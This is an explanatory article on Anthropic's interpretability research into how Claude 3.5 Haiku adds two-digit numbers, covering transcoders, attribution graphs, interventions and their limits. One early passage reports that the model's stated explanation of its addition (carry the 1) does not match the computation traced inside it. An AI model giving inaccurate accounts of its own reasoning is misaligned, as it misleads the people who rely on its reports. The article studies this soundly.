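# How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers: Anthropic's account and what outsiders can verify

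## What did Anthropic claim about addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and how did it look inside?

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a large language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece. The AI company Anthropic released it in October 2024 as the lightweight member of its Claude family. The model learned arithmetic from text, without anyone programming an addition routine into it, and it correctly answered every two-digit addition prompt in Anthropic's tests.

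On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers that examined, among other things, how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for following a model's computation from prompt to answer, with the sum 36+59 as a worked example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a range of behaviours, from rhyming to refusing harmful requests, and reports further results on addition. The same 27 people wrote both papers. Anthropic also published a post for general readers that day, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

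Anthropic's central claim is that the model splits the calculation in two. One chain of internal components estimates the total (the approximate-sum pathway), while another works out its last digit (the last-digit pathway). Combining "near 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95. Schoolbook addition instead works out the ones column, carries, and then adds the tens. The full diagram in *Circuit Tracing* also includes a path of intermediate precision, but Anthropic summarises the finding as a two-way split.

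Lindsey and colleagues describe lookup-table features that act between the inputs and the result. One of them, written _6 + _9, is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It makes answers ending in 5 more likely, largely through sum features, which represent some property of the total. The researchers compare the lookup-table features to the table of single-digit sums that many people know by heart.

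They also found the _6 + _9 feature active in text that hardly looks like arithmetic: a table of astronomical measurements, a column of costs, and academic citations where the volume number and the journal's founding date imply the year of publication.

The remaining claim is that the model's explanation of how it adds doesn't match its computation. The researchers asked it for 36+59 in one word, then asked for a brief explanation. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the computation behind the answer, 95, they found the same set of features as when the model was given only the sum, not the procedure it had described. This claim depends on the account of the pathways. If that account is wrong, the experiment shows only that the model gives the textbook explanation of a sum.

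### Tokens, layers and neurons

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. They produce new tokens one at a time, each in one forward pass, meaning one run through all the model's layers. Ameisen and colleagues plot the model's output over separate tokens for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the model produces 95 as one token in a single pass. It can't write down the 5 before working out the tens, so anything it does about the carry happens within that pass.

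At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention layers move information between positions. In the prompt "36+59=", they bring information about the 36 and the 59 to the position of the equals sign. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers then process the information at each position, using many simple units called neurons.

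Most neurons in an MLP layer are polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to work out what the layer does by looking at what activates each neuron. Researchers think neurons are polysemantic partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. This is called superposition.

Some researchers don't accept that this rules neurons out. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that studying raw neurons can produce useful insights, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a replication of one of Anthropic's case studies that used only neurons and got analogous results. Anthropic's team chose to look for better units than neurons.

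### Features and the replacement model

Those units are features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. It is active on few inputs and often has a meaning a person can name. For example, one feature might represent "ends in 9". Lindsey and colleagues call their own notion of a feature "fuzzy".

To find features the team trained a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, whose job is to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and used transcoders to study how the small model GPT-2 judges one number to be greater than another. Anthropic's version lets a feature at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream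 at layer ℓ, E for the matrix that turns it into feature activations, and D for the matrices that turn activations back into MLP output. Then

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

JumpReLU is a gate that sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold. The first line gives the activity of the features at layer ℓ. The second adds up the contributions of those features and the features in all earlier layers to get ŷ(ℓ), the transcoder's approximation of the real MLP output. Training reduces both the squared difference between the approximation and the real output, summed over layers, and a penalty on feature activity, which keeps features sparse. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

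The researchers build the replacement model by swapping the model's MLP layers for the transcoder and keeping the attention layers. Because this copy is imperfect, they build a local version for each prompt, in which they hold the attention patterns at the values the original model produced and add fixed corrections, called error nodes, for whatever the transcoder got wrong. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but they show how much of the computation the features leave unexplained. With these corrections, the local version gives exactly the same output as Claude 3.5 Haiku on that prompt, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence for anything.

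### The attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Its edges show how much each node contributed to each later one. For an edge from a source feature s to a target t,

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection, added up over every route from s to t that does not pass through another feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "ends in 9" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the _6 + _9 feature. The edge is then 1. Had "ends in 9" been inactive on this prompt, the edge would be zero however large the weight. Add up all the edges arriving at a feature and the total is its input, which the threshold then either passes or blocks.

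This addition works only because the researchers freeze the attention patterns (and a rescaling step inside the model). As a result, a graph accounts for what information moved from one position to another but not why it moved. In some cases, why it moved is the main thing to explain. Given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph shows little more than that "Sally" occurred earlier. Ameisen and colleagues say they have found many cases where this makes their graphs essentially useless. They chose case studies, including addition, where they judged that attention was not central.

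A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so an algorithm prunes it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by roughly 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so the researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. In a prompt about an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", for instance, they merge three features that respond to the word "Digital", because only its initial D matters there. The team tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough, so the simplified diagrams in the papers involve a fair amount of human judgement.

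Labelling features also takes judgement, but labels are easier to check for addition than in almost every other case. For each feature the team could draw an operand plot, a 100 by 100 grid showing how active the feature is for every sum a+b with both numbers from 0 to 99. Within that range, the plot fully describes what the feature responds to. The plots also exposed mistakes. For example, Ameisen and colleagues had mistaken a _6 + _9 feature for one that meant "the sum ends in 5" when they had only examples of ordinary text to go by. No such grid exists for features about rhyme or refusal, so similar mistakes would be much harder to catch there.

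### Why a graph is only a hypothesis

The graph describes the replacement model and may not describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, because two systems can give the same answers by different methods. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he asks readers to take with low confidence, compares this to sorting algorithms, which all put a list in order but work in quite different ways. He then built a small example of the problem, using a "model" that only computes absolute values. A transcoder trained on it normally found the right mechanism. But when one particular input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder acquired an extra feature, absent from the original model, that responded to that input and produced the full answer by itself. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since one memorised feature incurs a smaller penalty than three general ones.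 Olah thinks there is a limit to the problem, because a transcoder has to match the model at each layer and not just at the end.

The cross-layer design can also hide steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, studies a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew. The transcoder could represent a circuit of many steps as a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties favoured this. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary. If something similar happened with addition, the real mechanism could have more steps than the published diagram.

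This is why the researchers need interventions, in which they change a feature's activity inside the real model and record the effect. For example, Lindsey and colleagues used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features feed Texas features, which feed features for saying "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should not have had this effect.

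The experiments hold activity fixed up to a chosen layer. Within that range, a direct effect of one feature on another is bound to match the graph's prediction, so a match there is weaker evidence that the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. They also settled their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

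Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs give them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published examples are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even the successes capture only a small part of what the model does. The quarter is a rough measure of the researchers' own satisfaction on prompts they picked themselves, not the probability that a given published circuit is right. But the selection weakens the inference from "this happens on 36+59" to "this is how the model does arithmetic". The operand plots help support that inference for sums up to 99+99, but they don't cover longer numbers.

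### Three kinds of evidence

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, compares the shift from studying a model's inputs and outputs to studying its internals with psychology's shift from behaviourism to cognitive neuroscience. Someone outside Anthropic who wants to check the addition claims also has an option between these two ways of studying a model.

Every graph and intervention described above required having the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and being able to record and alter its activity as it ran. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the people with that access worked at Anthropic. The company later released tools for making attribution graphs, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but they are for open-weights models, those whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders have used such models to test the method. Goodfire's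 *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that cross-layer transcoders found interesting structure in the older model GPT-2, with hints that they may break up a computation differently from other tools of the kind. In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published further replications and extensions. Success on another model supports the method but doesn't establish what Claude 3.5 Haiku does with 36+59.

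The published data consists of the interactive graphs, feature visualisations and operand plots that Anthropic put online with the papers. Readers can open the graph for 36+59 and check whether a label fits its plot, or whether the simplified diagram leaves out something large. They can't use the data to try a new sum or an intervention that Anthropic did not run.

In API-only experiments, researchers send prompts through the provider's programming interface and get back text, or sometimes the probabilities of particular tokens. They can test a model on thousands of sums, look for mistakes that one account of its addition predicts and another does not, and ask it repeatedly how it got an answer. They cannot observe a lookup-table feature this way, or tell from a correct answer such as 95 which method the model used.

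## How does the reported circuit turn 36+59 into 95?

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't need the "calc:" prefix, but the researchers kept it to compare the model with a smaller, 18-layer research model, which adds much better with the prefix. They found similar families of features in both models, but used Claude 3.5 Haiku for their worked example because its patterns are clearer.

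Most of the computation happens at the equals sign, the last token before the answer, after attention has moved information about 36 and 59 there.

### From two numbers to a last digit and an estimate

At the tokens 36 and 59, separate input features represent each number's last digit, rough size and exact value. For 59, these are "ends in 9", "near 59" and "59". The features can be more abstract than their labels suggest. One feature for the digit 6 is active on many tokens that end in 6, but also on "six" and "June", the sixth month.

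The last-digit pathway runs as follows:

1. "Ends in 9", at the 59 token, feeds "add something ending in 9" at the equals sign. Ameisen and colleagues call this an add-function feature. It typically depends on one of the two numbers and ignores the other.
2. That feature and "ends in 6", from the 36 token, together activate the lookup-table feature _6 + _9.
3. The lookup-table feature activates the sum feature "sum ends in 5".

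The approximate-sum pathway has the same stages. "Add something near 57" feeds "near 36 plus near 60", which feeds "sum near 92".

Each of these labels gives only the rough location of a range, so no part of the circuit is adding 36 to 60 and getting 92 instead of 96. The fuzzy ranges that the researchers found are between 2 and 50 wide, so 59 can activate "near 57" and a total of 95 can activate "near 92".

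"Sum near 92" and "sum ends in 5" then feed another sum feature, "sum ends in 95", which promotes the output 95. This last feature works modulo 100, so it depends only on the last two digits of the total and would also respond to 96+99, which makes 195. Something else has to rule out 195 as the answer to 36+59. The size features probably do this, since they also directly promote outputs in their own range.

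### Reading the operand plots

The feature labels come largely from operand plots, where each cell shows how active a feature was at the equals sign on one of the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=".

If four of the features did exactly what their labels say, the plots would look like this, with the numbers in the same order as in 36+59. The counts are derived from the labels, not measured.

| Feature | Active when | Pattern on the plot | Active cells out of 10,000 |
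|---|---|---|---|
| Add something ending in 9 | b ends in 9 | 10 parallel stripes | 1,000 |
| _6 + _9 | a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 | a grid of separate points | 100 |
| Sum ends in 5 | a+b is 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195 | 20 diagonal lines | 1,000 |
| Sum ends in 95 | a+b is 95 or 195 | 2 diagonal lines | 100 |

A horizontal or vertical stripe means that the feature depends on only one of the numbers. Some add-function features activate when either number meets their condition, which gives stripes in both directions. A regular grid means that the feature depends on the last digit of each number, since the active cells repeat every ten steps in both directions. A diagonal means that the feature depends on the sum, which stays the same when one number rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, as in 36+59, 37+58 and 38+57.

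Size features show blurred versions of the same shapes. "Near 36 plus near 60" should appear as a single blurred spot around the cell for 36+60, and "sum near 92" as one thick diagonal band.

The plots can distinguish features that look the same in ordinary text. The lookup-table feature _6 + _9 and the sum feature "sum ends in 5" are both active just before a number ending in 5, which led the researchers to confuse them. On the plots, they differ at 37+58, which lies on a diagonal of the sum feature but not on the grid of the lookup-table feature. Working from text alone, Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling apart size features of different widths.

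The researchers pair the operand plot with an output weight plot, which shows which answers a feature directly promotes, and an embedding weight plot, which shows which number tokens directly activate it. The published output plots cover answers from 0 to 99, but the researchers used a version that runs to 999. On the shorter plots, a feature that promotes 95, 195 and 295 would look like one that promotes only 95.

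Not every feature fits neatly into these groups. Some are active on most of the 10,000 prompts, whatever the numbers. Others have odd, mixed patterns, and the researchers found that these features influence the output less. Features that depend on remainders commonly work modulo 10 or 100, but some work modulo 2, 5, 25 or 50.

### Why the model can't recognise a sum in one step

Both numbers are available at the equals sign, so why does the model use lookup-table features instead of a feature there that responds to every pair whose sum ends in 5?

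Ameisen and colleagues answer with what they call the parallelogram constraint. Suppose a feature gets an amount f(a) from the first number and an amount g(b) from the second, and is active when the two together exceed a threshold T. If it is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, then

f(1) + g(4) > T

f(2) + g(3) > T

Adding the two lines and regrouping the terms gives

[f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)] > 2T

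Two quantities that total more than 2T can't both be T or less. So the feature must also be active for 1+3, which is 4, or for 2+4, which is 6, and in either case it isn't a feature for "the sum is 5". The same is true of larger numbers. If a feature takes its input directly from the two numbers and is active for 36+59 and 37+58, it must also be active for 36+58, which is 94, or for 37+59, which is 96.

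A lookup-table feature for one ordered pair of digits doesn't have this problem. Swapping the second numbers in 36+59 and 16+29 gives 36+29 and 16+59, which still add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, so the feature is supposed to be active for them too. A sum feature can then read the lookup-table features instead of the numbers. Leaving order aside, the "sum ends in 5" feature needs to respond to any of the five digit pairs that produce that ending (0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 6+9 and 7+8).

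Some features that depend on the sum don't need this extra step. A feature that is active whenever a+b is more than 50 can be computed directly from the two numbers, with f(a) = a, g(b) = b and T = 50. It satisfies the constraint because if two sums are both above 50, swapping their second numbers always leaves at least one sum above 50. A feature does need the extra step if it has to be active for one total and inactive on both sides of it, as "sum ends in 5" does, or if it covers a narrow band such as "near 92".

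The argument depends on each number contributing separately, so that 36 contributes the same amount to the feature whether the other number is 59 or 58. Within a single attribution graph, the researchers ensure something close to this by freezing attention and the rescaling step. But the argument compares four different prompts, and in the real model both attention and rescaling can change between them. The argument also depends on no earlier layer having combined the two numbers, so it does not apply once the lookup-table features have done so.

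A second assumption is that the feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A component that multiplied two such totals could respond to only one exact sum. For whole numbers, for example, (a+b−4) × (6−a−b) is positive only when a+b is 5. Ameisen and colleagues say that the model's neurons and the transcoder's features both apply a threshold to a sum of inputs. If only the transcoder's features did this, the lookup-table features could be a by-product of the tool used to study the model.

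The companion paper describes the _6 + _9 feature as responding to a 6 and a 9 in either order, which is also puzzling. By the same algebra, if the two numbers contribute separately, a feature that is active for both 6+9 and 9+6 must also be active for 6+6 or 9+9. If it is active for neither, the numbers must have interacted before reaching it. Attention could be responsible, for example by giving one number more or less weight depending on the other.

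Even if every assumption holds, the constraint shows only that the model needs some intermediate step, which need not be a memorised table. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose a quite different step for three mid-sized models, which they say represent numbers as points on a helix. The evidence for a table in Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore has to come from the features the researchers found and the effects of changing them.

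### Combining 92 and 5

The pathways give the model the sum's rough size and exact last digit. Together, these could determine the answer if the model chose the number nearest the estimate that has the right last digit. This is an idealisation. Anthropic didn't report finding such a rule in the model, and the features represent ranges, not a single estimate.

If the estimate for 36+59 is 92, the nearby numbers ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, which are 7, 3 and 13 away. The rule therefore gives 95.

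The estimate doesn't have to be exact. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the rule gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. For 36+59, any estimate above 90 and below 100 works. An estimate of exactly 90 is equally close to 85 and 95, and a lower one is closer to 85.

This rule needs no carry step because it uses an estimate of the whole sum, which already includes the carried amount. In schoolbook addition, the 1 in 6 + 9 = 15 is carried to the tens column, where 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. Here, the last-digit pathway can discard that 1.

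The estimate therefore has to use more than the tens digits. With only a number in the thirties and a number in the fifties to go on, the sum could be anything from 80 to 98, and a final digit of 5 would still leave both 85 (as in 32+53) and 95. The size features have to reflect that 36 is in the upper half of the thirties and that 59 is nearly 60. If they place each number to within 2, the error in the sum is at most 4, which is small enough to single out 95.

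The network can behave this way without measuring distances. Ameisen and colleagues describe the pathways as interfering constructively, meaning that their effects add up where they agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last-digit pathway gives 4 points to every answer ending in 5. The size pathway gives 5 points to 92, and half a point less for each step away from it. Then 95 scores highest, with 4 + 3.5 = 7.5 points, while 85 scores 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 and 92 scores 5 from the size pathway alone.

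The outcome depends on how strong each pathway is. If the last-digit pathway gave only 1 point, 95 would score 4.5 and lose to 92. The nearest-number rule works only if the last digit is decisive, and the real model could weight the pathways differently on some sums. The precision of the features matters too. The 18-layer model, whose addition features are less precise, puts the right answer first on 98.6% of these prompts, compared with 100% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the imprecision may be the reason, but they don't test this.

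### Three paths or two

The circuit diagram in *Circuit Tracing* has three paths. The first handles the last digit. The second has moderate precision and goes through "near 36 plus near 60". The third has low precision and goes from broad input features, such as "near 30" and "near 59", through a lookup-table feature labelled "near 40 plus near 50". The second and third paths both lead to "sum near 92". Of these two, the companion paper describes only the one through "near 36 plus near 60", and calls it low-precision.

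The two-way summary is right about the kinds of information involved, since both size paths are about magnitude, but it omits that the model estimates magnitude at more than one scale. Under the nearest-number rule, the model needs the finer scale to distinguish some sums. For example, 36+59 and 36+49 have the same last digits, so _6 + _9 and "sum ends in 5" are active for both. "Near 40 plus near 50" is active for 36+59 even though 59 is some way from 50, so it should certainly be active for 36+49. Unless its strength differs enough between the two, none of these distinguishes 95 from 85. "Near 36 plus near 60" can, because 59 is close to 60 and 49 is not.

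A broad path may still be useful, because several overlapping wide ranges can narrow down a number better than any one of them, and a broad feature can help rule out answers such as 195. But the published diagram doesn't show how much each size path contributes to the final estimate.

The circuit is also less like a chain than the simpler account suggests. The _6 + _9 feature promotes answers ending in 5 both directly and through "sum ends in 5". Other features represent numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9_ and 95_, and could help with the tens digit without any estimate of size. Ameisen and colleagues say in one passage that features of this type have little influence on the output, but in another they count 9_ and 95_ among the important features in their graphs. One miscellaneous feature promotes "simple numbers", which include small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few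 others such as 360.

The three-path diagram omits features that the researchers considered necessary but boring, such as those for "this is a math problem". Because of these omissions, they chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams account for. So there is no figure for how often a model with only the displayed parts would answer 95, or add correctly.

### The same features on other sums

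A graph for one prompt can't show whether _6 + _9 is part of a general method or something peculiar to 36+59. To look beyond the single case, the researchers used global weights, which are connection strengths that don't depend on the prompt. The kind they used for addition, the virtual weight from a source feature s to a target feature t, is

V(s→t) = E(t) · [ D(s→ℓ₁) + … + D(s→ℓ₂) ]

Here D(s→ℓ) is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and E(t) is the pattern that activates the target. The layers run from the source's own, ℓ₁, to the last one before the target, ℓ₂. The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results, so the weight is large when the source writes a pattern that strongly activates the target. On any prompt, the edge in the attribution graph is this weight times the source's activity, plus whatever arrives through attention.

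Virtual weights are hard to use across the whole model. Millions of features write to the same residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them that has no effect because they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. In the 18-layer model, for example, some of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games were with features for car design and for base 64, a way of encoding data as text.

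For addition they could avoid much of the problem by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Most of the remaining connections made sense when the researchers compared the operand plots at both ends. Around the features from 36+59 they found several that the single graph doesn't show:

- "Add something ending in 9" also feeds _9 + _9 and _0 + _9, which a sum such as 40+59 would need.
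- "Sum ends in 5" receives input from lookup-table features for other pairs of digits, including 7 and 8.
- "Near 36 plus near 60" receives input from "add something near 62" as well as from "add something near 57".
- _6 + _9 feeds "sum ends in 15", "sum ends in 25" and others like them. The researchers think these become active when the right size features are active too.

The last connection shows how the model could use a small table for many sums without memorizing each two-digit sum separately. The _6 + _9 feature indicates that the answer ends in 5 for 6+9, 16+9 and 36+59, and the size features determine whether it is 15, 25 or 95. The pattern also fits the parallelogram constraint, since "sum ends in 5" takes input from several lookup-table features.

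Ameisen and colleagues call the result a "Graph of Heuristics". A heuristic here is a rule that narrows down the answer without settling it, such as "say something ending in a 5" or "say something around 50". The phrase adapts "Bag of Heuristics", Nikankin and colleagues' name for a similar finding about neurons in other models. "Graph" adds the claim that the rules build on one another, with simple facts about the inputs leading to facts about the sum. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the model's very last layers.

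The global weights are limited evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like the attribution graphs, they describe the replacement model rather than the original, and they leave out connections that run through attention. Anthropic's interactive map of addition weights, which has 2,931 features, covers the 18-layer model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the paper shows only some of the connections around the 36+59 circuit.

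## How well do Anthropic's own experiments support the circuit?

To test the circuit, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed parts of it while Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on 36+59, and recorded what happened to the other parts and to the answer. The results mostly fit the circuit diagram, but the procedure guarantees some of that fit, and much of the remaining evidence comes from a few wrong answers to one sum.

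### How the researchers suppressed a feature

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so there is no single place to switch it off. Subtracting its contribution again at every layer would go too far, because what the feature writes at layer 2 may already cause some of what the model produces at layer 3. The researchers avoid counting the effect twice with a procedure they call constrained patching:

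1. They run the model normally on "calc: 36+59=" and record its feature activity, MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They pick a supernode, multiply the activity of its features by a negative number, and calculate how this changes the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers.
3. They run the model on from the end of that range, with the MLP outputs inside the range fixed at the altered values. Later MLP layers respond freely, but the attention patterns stay as they were in the normal run.
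4. They compare the other supernodes and the scores of possible answers with the normal run.

According to the paper's text, Anthropic set each supernode to the negative of its normal value, but the results figure gives a factor of −2. Either way, the intervention did more than switch the features off. If a feature's normal activity is a, setting it to zero lowers it by a, setting it to −a lowers it by 2a, and setting it to −2a lowers it by 3a.

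### What happened to 36+59

| Suppressed features | Reported result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6", from the 36 | The last-digit pathway falls, the size pathway stays mostly intact, and the answer becomes 98 |
| "Ends in 9", from the 59 | The last-digit pathway falls, the size pathway stays mostly intact, and the answer becomes 91 |
| _6 + _9 | The answer spreads over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | The answer spreads over a wider band |
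| "Near 30" or "near 59" | The size pathway and the sum features it feeds fall, but the last-digit pathway does not |

The first two results support the claim that separate pathways compute the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. In both, the last digit is wrong but the answer stays in the nineties.

That account doesn't predict which wrong digit will appear. Ameisen and colleagues point out that 98 has the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. The global weights allow for this, since "add something ending in 9" also feeds the _9 + _9 feature. But it also feeds _0 + _9, which would give an answer ending in 9. And if the model used the remaining 6 twice after losing the 9, it should answer 92, but it answers 91. The researchers advise treating "such numerology" skeptically.

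If the estimate were exactly 92, the nearest-number rule would give 88, not 98. The rule would give 98 only if the estimate were above 93 or if other features, such as those for numbers beginning with 9, contributed.

A model that carried digits, as in schoolbook addition, could also have answered 98. If suppressing "ends in 6" made it treat the 6 as a 9, it would add 39 and 59 and get 98. The result for the size features doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either, because the last digit doesn't depend on the tens in schoolbook addition.

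Suppressing _6 + _9 is a better test. The researchers report that the answer then spreads over a range of about 5. A separate estimate of the sum's size would produce this spread once the last digit was gone, and it would be precise enough for the nearest-number rule. In schoolbook addition, the carried 1 comes from combining the 6 and the 9, so losing that combination should instead make answers in the eighties more likely.

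The result for "sum ends in 95" is harder to explain. The _6 + _9 feature comes earlier in the circuit, so it should still be active, and it directly promotes answers ending in 5. Answers such as 85 should therefore be likely. The researchers instead describe a wider band of answers and suggest that it may come from the "sum near 92" features, but this doesn't explain what happened to the preference for a final 5.

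The account also implies that if the size features are suppressed, the answer should still end in 5 but might have the wrong tens digit. For this test, the researchers discuss only the effect on other features, and their main plot of answers covers just the first four rows of the table. So the evidence that the size pathway controls the tens digit comes more from feature activity than from the model's answers.

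### Which results could have come out differently

In the circuit, "ends in 6" feeds _6 + _9, which feeds "sum ends in 5", which feeds "sum ends in 95". When the researchers suppress "ends in 6", _6 + _9 falls too, but the procedure almost guarantees direct effects like this one, which Ameisen and colleagues say they get "for free". The effects on the later sum features and the answer are the real test, because they have to pass through the model's own layers.

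The same caution applies to features that did not change. Knock-on effects cannot appear inside the patched range, so "sum near 92" would look untouched there even if the last-digit pathway normally influenced it. That probably isn't why it stayed the same. The later last-digit features did become less active, presumably through _6 + _9, so the patched range must have ended early enough for knock-on effects to reach them. If "sum near 92" sits in similar layers, it could have changed too.

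On a normal run, changing the features at the 36 token could also alter what the equals sign attends to, and so what information about either number reaches it. Freezing attention prevents this, so the experiment can show that the circuit works with attention fixed, but not that the model would respond the same way if attention could adjust.

The negative values make the results harder to interpret. A feature's value is positive when it is active and zero otherwise, so a negative value puts the model into a state that its features never produce on their own. The researchers use negative values because setting features to zero often has too little effect on the output. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even where the graph is right about what the features do.

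How strongly the researchers must suppress features to change an answer also depends on how they grouped them. In the acronym example from the same paper, suppressing the supernode for "the second letter is A" hardly affected the answer at a factor of −1, but did affect it at −5. That supernode contained one feature, while the one for an initial D contained six. A strong effect at a negative factor therefore shows that a group of features can change the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how heavily the model relies on that group in ordinary use.

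The researchers also typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. In the acronym example they chose the range that most reduced the score of the correct output. If they did the same for addition, their results overstate how much the answer 95 depends on each supernode. But choosing the range this way would not favour 98 over other wrong answers, so it can't easily explain why the answer stayed in the nineties.

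Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse". They usually suppress several features at once and check whether the effects go in the expected direction. The graph's predictions are much finer, covering every feature's effect on every other at every layer, and most remain untested.

### How closely the transcoder matches the model

The interventions take place in the real model, but the transcoder determines which features the researchers can suppress and what they expect to happen. Its accuracy therefore matters. The published figures come from two different models:

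| Largest transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18-layer research model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 30 million | 10 million |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 21.7% | about 11.5% |
| Features active per token | 235 | 88 |

Reconstruction error is the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output, relative to the size of the real output and averaged over layers. The 21.7% figure measures this difference, not the share of answers the transcoder gets wrong. It isn't specific to arithmetic, so the error on 36+59 could be higher or lower.

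*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, which is how well a transcoder imitates the MLP layers, from replacement, which is how well the whole model works when the transcoder takes their place. Replacement is a harder test because errors in early layers affect everything after them. Ameisen and colleagues found that, in the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts when no error nodes corrected it. They excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest cases.

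They also measured whether their graphs predict the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and recorded how much the features downstream of it changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph had ranked the effects in exactly the right order. The paper doesn't name the model used to measure this correlation.

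This is good evidence that the graphs pick out connections that matter, but the test was lenient in two ways. The researchers ignored the direction of each effect, so a graph that showed one feature exciting another when it really inhibited it would score just as well. They also applied each change over three layers, and direct effects within those layers are bound to match the graph.

In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences then accumulated from layer to layer. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders.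 The researchers suspect that the size goes wrong partly because the local replacement model leaves out the rescaling step.

The detailed results by layer are for the 18-layer model, whose transcoder has a lower reconstruction error than Claude 3.5 Haiku's. They therefore give little reason to expect Haiku's graphs to be more reliable over long distances. The addition circuit runs from the input tokens to the final layers, so it involves the kind of long-range predictions that were weakest in this test. The researchers observed the answers 98 and 91 in the real model, so those results don't depend on the predictions.

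### The feature with the wrong label

The end of *Circuit Tracing* admits that the researchers made "numerous mistakes" when they used ordinary text to label addition features. For example, they first labelled the _6 + _9 feature "sum ends in 5".

No intervention on 36+59 would have exposed this mistake, because under either label the feature should be active on this prompt and suppressing it should make 95 less likely. Telling the labels apart required the operand plots, which cover other sums.

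Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels before measuring any effects, but this precaution doesn't help when a wrong label predicts the same results as the right one. The plots are the main reason to trust the labels for the addition features, and the interventions add little further support.

### Could the lookup table be an artefact?

Even if the label is right, the table could be a product of the method. Anthropic warned in its post for general readers that some of the mechanisms it sees may be artefacts of its tools. In the case of addition, Claude 3.5 Haiku might combine the 6 and the 9 in some other way, which the transcoder then represents as a table.

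Suppressing the _6 + _9 feature can't show whether the model looks up the last digit or calculates it. Suppression removes the feature's output, which is roughly "the answer ends in 5". Removing the same output at the same point would cause the same disruption whether the model had looked up a stored digit pair or calculated the digit.

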